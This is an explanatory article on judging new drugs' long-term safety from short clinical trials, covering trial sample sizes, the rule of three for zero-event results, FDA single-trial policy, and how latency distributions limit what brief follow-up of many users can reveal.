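# Deciding about a new medical treatment when only short-term data exist

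## What do trials show when a treatment is new, and what do they leave open?

A new drug, vaccine or gene therapy usually reaches patients after clinical trials that followed people for months, or a few years at most. Many patients then take the drug for decades, and a gene therapy can act in the body for life. Regulators, doctors and patients therefore have to decide about a treatment before anyone has lived with it for as long as its users will. Judging its long-term effects starts with what the short trials found and how researchers ran them.

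### How a trial compares groups, and why benefit sets its size

Most of the evidence on a new treatment comes from randomised controlled trials. Researchers recruit volunteers, and a computer assigns each one at random to the new treatment or to a comparison, which may be a placebo (a dummy treatment) or an existing drug. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, even in traits that nobody thought to measure. If one group then does better by more than chance would readily produce, the treatment is the likely reason. In a blinded trial, neither the participants nor their doctors know who is getting which treatment. Blinding matters for harms as well as benefits because, as Singh and Loke (2012) point out in *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, doctors who expect a side effect are more inclined to look for it and report it. They add that randomisation makes the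 comparison fair only at the start, since people later drop out or change treatment, possibly more in one group than the other.

Before a trial begins, statisticians work out how many people it needs. They fix a false-alarm rate, usually 5%, and a power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If an outcome happens to a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of the other, then with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power the number needed in each group is roughly

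n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose a painkiller's maker expects relief in 30% of people on placebo and 45% on the drug. A trial needs about 160 people per group to detect that difference. If the drug also doubles the risk of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 people without it, detecting the increase takes about 23,500 people per group, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the groups, which is now only 0.1 percentage points.

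*Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) gives nearly the same figure, along with a real example. A 2007 analysis of pooled trials linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to 43% higher odds of a heart attack. In the control groups, about 36 in every 10,000 patients had one. Confirming an increase of that size in a single trial would take about 60,000 people.

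Drug companies make their trials large enough to detect a benefit, and they seldom run them longer than proving that benefit requires. The trials may therefore be too small or too short to detect differences in harm. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* (Phillips, Hazell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trial of the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel with 171 people in its safety analysis. Harmful events occurred in 16.7% of one group and 21.8% of the other, and the investigators reported no significant increase. A trial that small had a 13% chance of detecting such a difference.

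Trial participants are also a selected group. The trials of varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, largely excluded people with psychiatric illness or heart disease, though both are common among smokers.

### Adverse events, background rates and latency

An adverse event is any harmful occurrence after treatment, even a broken leg, whether or not the treatment caused it. The background rate is how often an event happens in similar people who did not get the treatment, which researchers can estimate from a trial's placebo group. Follow-up is how long researchers observe participants after treatment starts. Latency is the time between exposure to a treatment and when a harm it causes appears.

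Estimates of a drug's cancer risk can depend on how long researchers assume the drug takes to cause a tumour, as a dispute over the diabetes drug pioglitazone shows. In a large trial called PROactive, 14 of 2,605 people on the drug developed bladder tumours, against 6 of 2,633 in the control group. The investigators judged that the 11 tumours found in the first year had appeared too soon for the drug to have caused them, and excluding those leaves 6 against 3. Singh and Loke think a year may be long enough. They keep the early tumours, drop one benign tumour from the control group, and get 14 against 5, a risk 2.83 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 7.85. They call this conclusive proof, which is too strong for 19 tumours and an interval that almost includes 1. But the signal was there in 2005, about five years before anyone warned patients, and excluding the first-year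 tumours hid it.

### What regulators have in hand at approval

For drugs that people will take long-term for conditions that are not life-threatening, European and US regulators use ICH E1, an international guideline from the mid-1990s. It recommends that at least 1,000 to 1,500 people be exposed to the drug in total, including 300 for six months and 100 for a year. The guideline gives no reasons for choosing 300 and 100. If a drug harmed 1 user in 100 within a year, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no cases in a group of 100.

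Duijnhoven and colleagues used public assessment reports to count the people studied before approval for 200 new medicines approved in the European Union between 2000 and 2010. For the 161 medicines that were not for rare diseases, the median was 1,708 people, including healthy volunteers and people who took only one dose. This was little higher than the median of 1,480 that a British review found in the late 1980s. For rare-disease medicines, the median was 438. Of the 84 medicines meant for chronic use, 67 (80%) met the one-year minimum, but 49 had been taken for a year by fewer than 1,000 people. Duijnhoven and colleagues propose raising the long-term minimum to 1,000 or 1,500 people, but acknowledge that this would delay new medicines and that most of those involved would not accept the delay.

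In the United States, the number of trials behind each drug approval has fallen. Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined the novel drugs approved by the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), from 2016 to 2024. The mean number of trials per approval fell from 3.41 to 1.39. The share of approvals based on three or more trials fell from 59% in 2016 to under 6% in 2024, when 69% were based on one trial.

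The means probably give extra weight to heavily studied drugs. A single diabetes drug with nine trials raised the 2023 mean from 1.85 to 2.49, more than one drug among the dozens approved that year could have done if each counted once. The shares are more reliable. Narayan and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether changes in law and policy caused the decline, and the pandemic makes the 2020 and 2021 figures harder to interpret.

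An earlier paper, *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, compared approvals in 1995–1997, 2005–2007 and 2015–2017. It found that, over time, drugs were approved on fewer main trials with less rigorous designs, but the trials lasted longer.

### One main trial as the US default

American law has required "adequate and well-controlled" trials of effectiveness since 1962, and the FDA long took this to mean at least two trials. In 1997 Congress let the agency accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or results from related drugs. In February 2026 Vinay Prasad, head of the FDA's biologics centre, and Martin Makary, the FDA's commissioner, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one sound trial with confirmatory evidence would be the agency's default from then on.

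A second trial guards against a lucky result. If a company tests an inert substance, one trial will favour it by chance about 250 times in 10,000, while two trials will both favour it about 6 times in 10,000 (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625). In their case for relying on one trial, Prasad and Makary argue that this protection matters less now that companies know how a drug works and can watch its effects on the body than it did when they tested substances almost blindly. They estimate that a main trial costs 30 to 150 million dollars, and expect reviewers to scrutinise a single trial more closely. They say the FDA may still require more trials if a drug's mechanism is vague, or if it acts on a short-term or surrogate outcome, meaning an early measurement such as cholesterol used in place of the outcome patients care about.

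The strength of that argument depends on how many of the drugs that reach a main trial work. If 1,000 such drugs each go through a single trial with 90% power, and 100 of them work, the trials will give about 90 true successes and 22 false ones, so about a fifth of the successes will be false. If 500 of the drugs work, under 3% of the successes will be false. In its revised draft guidance, the FDA acknowledges that one trial at the usual threshold may not be enough when biologists understand the disease and the drug poorly.

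Early criticism was mostly about how the FDA made the change. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asking what data lay behind the decision and whether the two officials had consulted anyone. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, noted that over half of approvals already rested on one trial plus supportive evidence. He worried mainly that a short article left too much unexplained. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly run the FDA's drug centre, gave the policy as one of his reasons for leaving. *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, published by Clinical Supply Leader, reports that leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued in September 2026 against making one trial a "rigid, default position". By December, Makary and Prasad had both left their posts.

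For long-term safety, the bigger problem is that calculating the odds of a chance result addresses false claims of benefit, not the opposite error of missing a real harm. A second trial guards against missed harms by putting more people on the drug, and a company that drops it without enlarging the remaining trial loses that exposure. The revised draft, FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), acknowledges that trials good enough to prove effectiveness may be too small or too short to show that a drug is safe, and that the company may then need a larger, longer or additional trial. It refers companies to ICH E1 for the numbers.

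Much will depend on how reviewers apply the FDA's new default of a single trial. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) that reviewers must now justify asking for a second trial, and that the default also covers drugs for common diseases. Cancer and rare-disease drugs were often approved on one trial already. Fairly healthy people take some drugs for common conditions for years, and an overlooked harm in those drugs would affect the most users.

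### Four things a short trial leaves open

Some harms are too rare for a trial to detect. After the FDA approved felbamate, an epilepsy drug, doctors began reporting aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, at several times the historical rate. A harm like that can occur within months and still not appear among a couple of thousand participants. Detecting such harms requires studying more people, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a risk a trial might have missed.

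Enrolling more people in a short trial doesn't help it detect harms that appear late. If a drug causes a cancer that takes eight years to show itself, a six-month trial of 100,000 people will not detect it. Singh and Loke warn that pooling trials too short to detect a cancer risk with longer ones can dilute the signal from the longer trials. Until researchers have followed patients long enough to observe a late harm directly, people have to infer the risk from the drug's mechanism, animal studies and what similar drugs have done.

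Harms that build up with exposure are easy to confuse with late harms, since neither appears at first. The cancer drug doxorubicin damages heart muscle, and the risk rises with the total dose a patient has received. The early months can mislead because the hazard (the rate of harm among patients who have not yet had it) rises as treatment continues. Doctors can often monitor the damage and stop treatment in time, but stopping may not help a patient in whom a slow cancer has already begun.

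Some benefits also fade. Protection from some vaccines wanes within a year or two, and the body can adapt to a drug so that it does less. A six-month trial shows the effect only over those six months. Under the FDA's draft guidance on individualised genetic therapies, which Arnold & Porter summarise, a company should keep collecting data on a therapy's effect after approval if there are signs that the effect may wear off. A fading benefit can turn a good decision bad without any new harm, because the user still bears the original risks for less benefit.

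### An invented drug

A made-up case with invented numbers illustrates these unknowns. A company has developed a daily pill that prevents heart attacks and is meant for lifelong use. It gave the pill to 3,000 people and a placebo to another 3,000, and followed everyone for six months. That makes 1,500 person-years of observation in each group (3,000 people times half a year). Nobody on the pill had liver failure or developed a cancer caused by the drug. The trial treated ten times as many people for six months as ICH E1 recommends, but it treated nobody for a year.

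Three people considering the pill stand to gain different amounts because their risks of having a heart attack without it differ. Each year, the pill prevents 5 heart attacks among 1,000 people like the high-risk user, 1 among 1,000 like the middle-risk user, and 0.1 among 1,000 like the low-risk user. If the benefit lasts for thirty years, their chances of being spared a heart attack over that time are roughly 15%, 3% and 0.3%. A real trial of this size and length would record too few heart attacks to establish these figures, so researchers would have to estimate them from a surrogate such as cholesterol, combined with each user's background rate. For now, this example assumes the figures are correct.

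Suppose the pill does cause liver failure, in 0.5 of every 1,000 users a year. Trials like this one would have 0.75 cases on average, and nearly half would have none. For every liver failure, people like the high-risk user would avoid ten heart attacks, and people like the middle-risk user would avoid two. People like the low-risk user would suffer five liver failures for every heart attack they avoided.

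## How large a risk can go unseen in a trial with no cases?

The invented heart pill's trial recorded no liver failures, though the pill might still cause them. Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how large a risk could still plausibly hide behind a clean result. If none of n people had the event, the upper limit on its risk is about 3/n. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, trace the rule's first discussion in medical journals to 1975. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made it widely known in 1983 with a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

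### Where the three comes from

Let p be the chance that a participant has the event during the trial. Each person then has a chance of 1 − p of escaping it. If one person's outcome has no bearing on another's, the chance that all n people escape is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, look for the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

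(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. This shortcut works well for trials with more than about 30 people. Even with 20, it gives 15%, compared with an exact figure of about 14%.

For the 3,000 people on the invented pill, the limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000 within six months. The ICH E1 guideline recommends treating 300 people for six months, which gives a limit of 1 in 100, and 100 people for a year, which gives 3 in 100. In Duijnhoven and colleagues' count of European approvals, the median medicine was studied in 1,708 people, which gives a limit of about 1 in 570. Many of those people took the drug only briefly, so the limit for long-term users is higher.

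The rule also applies to subgroups. If 300 of the 3,000 people on the pill were over 80, the limit for people over 80 would be 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 1,000 for everyone on the pill.

Eypasch and colleagues wanted their fellow surgeons to stop treating the absence of a complication in a series as proof of safety. They collected published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations, depending on the series. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to declare such an operation the method of choice based on a single series.

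### What a 95% limit means

The table shows how often a trial with 3,000 people on the pill, like the invented one, would record no cases for various true risks.

| True risk within six months | Average number of cases among 3,000 | Chance of no cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.75 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

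A risk above 1 in 1,000 would make a trial with no cases unlikely. Lower risks fit the result better, and zero risk fits it best, so the limit of 1 in 1,000 is not an estimate of the pill's risk. Eypasch and colleagues add that a small series of operations has a higher limit than a large one only because it provides less information, not because the operation is more dangerous.

Hammad and colleagues explain that the 95% describes how the method performs over many repetitions. If researchers ran many trials and calculated a limit each time, at least 95% of the limits would lie above the true risk. This does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the pill's risk is below 1 in 1,000. The probability for a particular pill also depends on what people knew beforehand. After zero cases in 3,000 people, a doctor should still worry more about a drug whose close relatives damage the liver than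 about a vitamin. Bayesian versions of the rule include that earlier knowledge as a prior.

The choice of 5% is a convention. *Detecting a single event* (Bland, 2013) sets the chance of seeing no cases at 2.5%, as for the upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval, which raises the limit to about 3.7/n. For 99% confidence the limit is about 4.6/n, which for the pill is 1.5 in 1,000.

Researchers can also calculate the limit using person-time. With 1,500 person-years in the pill group, the limit is 2 liver failures per 1,000 users a year. This calculation treats all months of use as alike, so it puts no limit on harms that start later. At the limit of 2 liver failures, the pill would still prevent more events than it causes in high-risk users, for whom it prevents 5 heart attacks per 1,000 people a year, but not in middle-risk users, for whom it prevents 1.

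### When the harm also happens without the drug

The rule works best for events that hardly ever happen to untreated people, because a single case then stands out, but the limit can still be far above the background rate. Hammad and colleagues, who work for drug companies, give the example of 6,000 patients followed for six months without a liver failure, which puts the limit at 1 per 1,000 person-years. If the background rate is 1 per 100,000, the researchers can rule out only increases of more than a hundredfold.

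A trial is unlikely to have no cases of a common event. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes the plan for a safety study of methoxyflurane, an inhaled painkiller for emergencies. If none of 1,250 patients had a liver event, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the risk at 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 liver events among such patients anyway. They could not use the rule of three to judge whether 16 or 20 cases were too many, so they added a comparison group of similar size.

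When untreated people also have the event, researchers have to detect a difference between two rates, which takes far more people. The sample-size formula given earlier comes from comparing that difference with the variation expected by chance. With n people per group, the observed difference is typically off from the true one by about one standard error, which is √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n). To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of that, the true difference must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Squaring 2.8 gives the formula's 7.84.

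Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 in 1,000 takes 23,500 people per group, which would produce about 24 cases on placebo and 47 on the drug. A trial the size of the invented one, with 3,000 per group, would average 3 cases on placebo and 6 on the drug, and the same formula gives it about a 17% chance of a significant result. The exact tests that suit such small counts would find the difference even less often.

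The same extra harm is harder to detect when the event is already common. Suppose the drug still harms 1 extra person in 1,000, but 10 in 1,000 have the event without it. Detecting the rise from 10 to 11 takes about 163,000 people per group. So a drug that slightly raises the risk of something ordinary, such as a heart attack, can injure many more people before anyone notices than a drug that causes a rare and peculiar disease.

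When only the treated group has no cases, the ratio of its risk to the controls' risk is zero, and the usual formula for the ratio's margin of error doesn't work. In *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*, Möller and Ahrenfeldt (2021) compare methods that do work, and argue that such a trial can still be informative, although researchers often conclude that it was too small to show anything. With no cases among 200 treated people and 20 among 200 controls, most of the methods put the treated group's risk below 40% of the controls' risk. With no cases among 20 treated people and 2 among 20 controls, the upper limit ranged from about 2 to 5 times the controls' risk, depending on the method, so that result shows very little. When neither group has a case, the ratio is undefined, and analysts pooling several trials can include that trial only if they use differences in risk instead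 of ratios.

### How people misuse the limit

The 3 in the rule of three is a limit on the average number of cases in groups of n patients, so the next n patients could have more than three, as Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) point out in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*. If the pill's risk were 1 in 1,000, about a third of groups of 3,000 would have four cases or more. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, explain the rule as meaning that after n patients without an event, three events among another n would be quite possible, which could lead readers to take three as the maximum.

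After a trial of n patients with no cases, Tuyl and colleagues put the confidence that the next n patients will have no more than three cases at between 87.5% and 93.75%, and suggest a "Rule of Four" for this purpose. The same figures come from treating each case as a coin toss between two equal groups that face the same risk. If four cases occur, the chance that all four fall in the second group is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 6.25%. With five cases it is about 3%, the first value below 5%.

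Another mistake is to compare a new treatment's upper limit with an old treatment's known rate. In an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, the standard contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on scans, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167. Its upper limit is 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate, only because so few people have had it. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the result is weak evidence about which agent is safer.

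In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate when there are no cases among n patients. For the pill, that would be 1 in 7,500 within six months. In one of their examples, a hospital had two serious incidents in 500 feeding-tube insertions, a rate of 0.4%. It then made a radiologist check every tube, and had no incidents in the next 125 insertions. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.4%, which makes the new policy look worse, while their formula gives 0.32%, which they take as a sign that the risk has fallen. That conclusion is too strong, because even if the radiologist made no difference, there was a 61% chance of seeing no incidents in 125 insertions. Their best estimate is fairer than a worst case, but it is still based on few patients.

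Adding upper limits together is even worse. If nobody among the 3,000 had any of ten serious conditions, the limit for each is 1 in 1,000, and the sum suggests that the risk of having at least one could be as high as 1 in 100. But the rule also applies to the ten conditions as a group, so the limit for having at least one is still 1 in 1,000. Adding the limits means assuming that the risk of every condition is as high as it could plausibly be. Quigley and colleagues make the general point that combining such limits compounds the pessimism well beyond the intended 5%.

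A pessimistic estimate of one risk can also make another risk look too small. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe the newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8% when they used the rule of three's upper limit as the test's false-alarm rate, but 5.3% when they used their best estimate of that rate. Similarly, a patient who turns down a new drug because of the upper limit on its risk still faces the risks of the untreated disease.

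Regulators also use the rule of three to classify some side effects. European product leaflets sort side effects into frequency bands, which *Adverse drug reactions of leukotriene receptor antagonists in children with asthma* lists. For example, "uncommon" means at least 1 in 1,000 but under 1 in 100, and "rare" means at least 1 in 10,000 but under 1 in 1,000. Hammad and colleagues explain that when a harm comes to light only after approval, through reports from doctors and patients, regulatory guidance tells companies to use the rule of three instead of dividing the number of reports by the estimated number of users. That division is unreliable because many cases go unreported and companies often have to guess the number of users from sales. But the rule can put a harm that never appeared in the trials in a more frequent band than one that did. In a programme of 2,500 people, a harm that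 affected one participant would count as rare, at 0.4 per 1,000, while a harm that affected nobody would get an upper limit of 1.2 per 1,000 and count as uncommon.

### How hard anyone looked

Every calculation so far assumes that researchers would have noticed a case. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, say that readers of a claim of zero events should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Researchers who ask participants about symptoms on a checklist find substantially more adverse events than those who wait for participants to report them. If a trial's doctors recognise only half the cases, the upper limit doubles, to 2 in 1,000 within six months for the pill. They are unlikely to overlook liver failure, but they could easily miss low mood or poor sleep.

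Watching one group more closely causes the opposite error. ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, can cause a dry cough. Hammad and colleagues warn that trial staff may guess from a cough which patients are on the drug, watch them more closely and so record more of their other ailments.

Differences in wording and definitions can also affect how many cases are counted. One doctor may write "tiredness", another "fatigue" and a third "lethargy", and a table with a row for each can hide an increase that the total would reveal. One laboratory may count blood potassium as low below 3.5 units and another only below 3.0. Broad categories include more of the true cases but also more unrelated ones, which can dilute a real difference between the groups. Hammad and colleagues suggest starting with a broad search and then narrowing it.

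Journal articles often leave out harms that researchers recorded. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2013) compared the US public registry entries for 202 trials with the published articles. The registry entries listed all serious adverse events for each group in 99% of the trials, and the articles did so in 63%. Loke and colleagues advise reviewers to assume that if an article does not mention harms, the researchers either did not look for them or did not record them. Such omissions are also common outside drug research. In *Harms of massage in persons with cancer or receiving treatment for cancer*, a 2026 review, 34 of 63 studies reported nothing about adverse events.

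When researchers do report harms, they usually analyse them crudely. *Understanding current practice, identifying barriers and exploring priorities for adverse event analysis*, a survey of trial statisticians, summarises the main faults from earlier reviews. Researchers count a person who had five seizures the same as a person who had one, and they reduce measurements to "normal" or "abnormal". Reducing measurements this way can hide a harm. If the pill raised everyone's liver enzymes by a fifth, perhaps nobody would become "abnormal", but the averages of two groups of 3,000 would clearly differ.

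Phillips, Sauzet and Cornelius (2020), in *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data*, found 73 better methods in 44 articles. Some are graphs that show all the adverse events in a trial at once, and others are tests or estimates that allow for how long each person took the drug. Thirteen are Bayesian, and many of these give the probability that the drug raises a risk, or raises it by more than a chosen amount. Most of the 73 can handle harms that nobody had thought of in advance, but testing many harms at once is still difficult. Comparing 200 kinds of event at the 5% level would produce up to ten false alarms on average for a harmless drug, and a threshold strict enough to prevent them would miss most real harms. Most researchers still print a table of counts and percentages, and Phillips and Cornelius (2025), in *Trials special series*, call the analysis and reporting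 of harms "rudimentary".

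## Can many people followed briefly stand in for a few followed for years?

Under the rule of three, the upper limit on a risk falls as person-time grows. Researchers can add person-time by following more people or by following the same people longer. Once a drug is on sale, adding people is much faster. A million new users contribute a million person-years in one year, while the 3,000 people on the invented heart pill would need more than 300 years to contribute as many. Whether a year of data from a new user is as informative as a tenth year from a long-term user depends on how the hazard of a harm changes over time.

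### The person-time argument

Cremieux, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about statistics and medicine, argues in an essay that having many users can mostly make up for short follow-up. The essay is aimed at people who avoid a drug because they expect it to eventually harm most of its users.

A data centre installs 10,000 cooling fans and monitors them for eighteen months. The fans run for a total of 96.2 million hours and 700 of them fail, which is about 7.3 failures per million hours. At that rate, a fan lasts more than fifteen years on average, and half of them will have failed after about eleven. The engineers learn this in eighteen months because some fans fail early, and with enough fans they can work out the rate for all of them from those early failures.

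Cremieux applies the same reasoning to people. If billions of people receive a vaccine, billions of person-years accumulate almost at once, and those who react soonest will expose a major risk. A widely used drug that put 1% of its users in hospital each year would cause tens of thousands of extra admissions. Researchers would see the increase in several countries and several kinds of data, and it would be larger at higher doses and after longer use. Cremieux accepts that very rare harms and harms that take a long time to appear call for continued follow-up, but says no drug has ever severely harmed most of its users after a long delay.

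GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, are a current example, and Cremieux also discusses fears about their long-term effects. Xie (2025) used US Department of Veterans Affairs records to compare 215,970 people who started a GLP-1 drug with people on other diabetes treatments. The study covered 7.2 million person-years, but the median follow-up was 3.68 years, and only a quarter of participants were followed for more than 5.37 years. It can put tight limits on the size of harms that appear within a few years of starting, but it provides almost no information about harms that take fifteen years to appear. Another seven million person-years with similarly short follow-up would add almost none.

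### When the hazard is not constant

The fan calculation assumes that a fan is as likely to fail in its tenth year as in its first. Cremieux says in a footnote that this is "not a critical assumption" and only keeps the example simple. Engineers can fit curves that let the failure rate change over time, but if the bearings wear out in year six, eighteen months of data contain no wear-out failures to fit those curves to, however many fans are tested.

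A reader of the essay replied with the example of tobacco. If 1,000 people smoke a pack a day for one year and 50 people smoke a pack a day for twenty, both groups contribute 1,000 person-years, but far more of the 50 will fall ill. Among regular smokers, the extra rate of lung cancer rises with roughly the fourth power of years of smoking. On that rule, the 50 long-term smokers would have 20⁴, or 160,000, times as many smoking-related lung cancers as the 1,000 who smoked for a year.

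Some drug harms occur at a fairly steady rate over years of treatment. Older antipsychotic drugs, for example, can cause tardive dyskinesia, involuntary movement of the face and limbs. In a long-running New York study, about 5% of patients had it after one year of treatment, 18.5% after four years and 40% after eight. At those rates, 1,000 patients treated for one year and 125 treated for eight years would each produce about 50 cases, so following many people briefly is a fair substitute here for following a few for years.

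As with tobacco, the risk from hydroxychloroquine, a drug for lupus and arthritis, rises with years of use. At the recommended dose, under 2% of users have retinal damage within ten years, but almost 20% have it after twenty. Fifty people treated for twenty years would have about ten cases, while 1,000 people treated for one year would have at most two.

A changing hazard can also distort comparisons between groups. Bender and Beckmann (2019), in *Limitations of the incidence density ratio as approximation of the hazard ratio*, simulated trials with rising and falling hazards in which one group had longer follow-up than the other. Suppose the hazard of some illness rises in proportion to time, and patients on a harmless drug stay in a trial for two years while those on placebo leave after one. The drug group will have twice as many cases per person-year, so the drug will appear to double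 the risk.

### How much latencies vary

Cremieux is right that people vary, so some cases of a slow harm will come early, but how many do depends on how much people vary. Suppose a million people start the invented heart pill on the same day, and it eventually gives 1% of them cancer, with a median latency of ten years. That makes 10,000 cases, half of them within ten years. The number of cases researchers can see after t years is 10,000 times the share of latencies shorter than t.

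Latencies usually follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms follow a bell curve. Most cases fall fairly near the median, with a long tail of late ones. Ottino-Loffler, Scott and Strogatz (2017), in *Evolutionary dynamics of incubation periods*, measure the spread with a dispersion factor. If the median is ten years and the factor is 2, about two-thirds of cases come between five years (10 ÷ 2) and twenty years (10 × 2). The factor is e^σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of latency. In this example, the share of cases within t years is Φ(ln(t/10)/σ), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x.

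If σ is 1, the share in the first year is Φ(−2.30), or 1.07%, about 107 cases. If σ is 0.5, the share is Φ(−4.61), or about 2 in a million, 0.02 cases. The table shows the expected number of cases over the first five years for several dispersion factors and for a constant hazard with the same ten-year median.

| Years since starting | Factor 1.4 (σ = 0.34) | Factor 1.65 (σ = 0.5) | Factor 1.9 (σ = 0.64) | Factor 2.7 (σ = 1) | Constant hazard |
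|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 2 | 107 | 670 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 6 | 61 | 538 | 1,294 |
| 3 | 2 | 80 | 304 | 1,143 | 1,877 |
| 5 | 197 | 829 | 1,401 | 2,441 | 2,929 |

With a factor of 1.65, a million users would almost certainly have no cases in the first year. The rule of three would then put the upper limit at 3 cases per million person-years. If the hazard were constant, that would imply at most about 90 cases of the cancer among these users over thirty years. The true figure is about 9,900, some 110 times as many.

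Adding users helps little. Researchers need about three expected cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A million users followed for one year reach that number only if the dispersion factor is at least 1.96. With a hundred million users, the factor must be at least 1.66. If the original million are followed for a second year instead, 1.60 is enough. In this example, a second year of follow-up helps slightly more than a hundredfold increase in users, because the share of cases that have appeared rises very steeply with time early in a lognormal distribution.

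The argument is much stronger against the fear that Cremieux set out to answer. Suppose the pill eventually harmed half of the million users. With a factor of 1.9, about 83 cases would appear in the first year. With a factor of 1.65, only one would appear in the first year, but more than 300 would appear by the end of the second. A severe harm to most users could hardly stay hidden for several years unless its latency varied very little. A harm to 1% of them could stay hidden for longer, and that would still matter to some users. Among 1,000 high-risk users, the pill would prevent 150 heart attacks over thirty years, which would easily outweigh 10 cancers. Among 1,000 low-risk users, it would prevent only 3 heart attacks, too few to outweigh the same number of cancers.

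Early cases are also harder to notice when the cancer is already common. If this one affects 1 in 1,000 people a year, a million users would have about 1,000 cases anyway, and 107 more would raise the total by 11%. Chance is unlikely to produce an increase that large, but a difference in age or smoking between users and non-users could easily explain it.

### What biology says about the spread

In March 1914, 93 people caught typhoid at a church dinner in Hanford, California, from spaghetti prepared by a woman who carried the bacteria without symptoms. Because they were all infected on the same day, investigators could time each illness. The first began after 3 days and the last after 29, and the most common delay was 6 days. Ottino-Loffler and colleagues report similar distributions of delays for many infections, with dispersion factors, which measure how widely the delays vary, of about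 1.1 to 1.5. The factors are typically 1.4 to 1.9 for cancers, including bladder tumours in dye workers and leukaemia after radiation.

A factor of 1.9 gives about two first-year cases in the pill example, and lower factors give fewer. The figure of 107 requires more variation than researchers typically observe in cancers. So if a drug starts new cancers that take a decade to appear, following many users for one year probably won't reveal them.

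Ottino-Loffler and colleagues explain the variation with a model in which one mutant cell appears among healthy ones. At each step a cell divides and its copy replaces a neighbour, and the disease begins when the mutants have taken over. If the mutants multiply much faster than healthy cells, most of the variation comes from the wait to replace the last few healthy ones, like a collector's wait for the last card in a set. If they have almost no advantage, their numbers rise and fall at random, and the time to takeover varies more, with factors of about 1.7. This may be why cancers are more variable than infections, though the researchers present that as speculation. In their model, two equally healthy people who receive the same dose can fall ill at very different times by chance alone.

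Other theories also imply few early cases. In *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis in Relation to the Age Distribution*, Armitage and Doll suppose that a cell undergoes a first change and multiplies into a growing clone, and that a second change in any of the clone's cells makes that cell cancerous. The hazard starts close to zero because a small clone has few cells that could change, and it climbs as the clone grows. When researchers expose animals to a carcinogen continuously, the cancer rate often rises as a power of time. If the pill's cancers followed such a curve, with the total rising as the fifth power of time at first and a median of ten years, there would be 0.07 cases in the first year.

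Radiation experts make the same allowance in practice. *ProZES* is a program that estimates how likely it is that past radiation caused a person's cancer. It multiplies the estimated risk by 1/(1 + (t₀/t)^η), where t is the time since exposure, t₀ is the median latency period and η controls how abruptly the risk appears. If η is 4, the multiplier is 50% at t₀, 6% at half of t₀ and 0.01% at a tenth of t₀.

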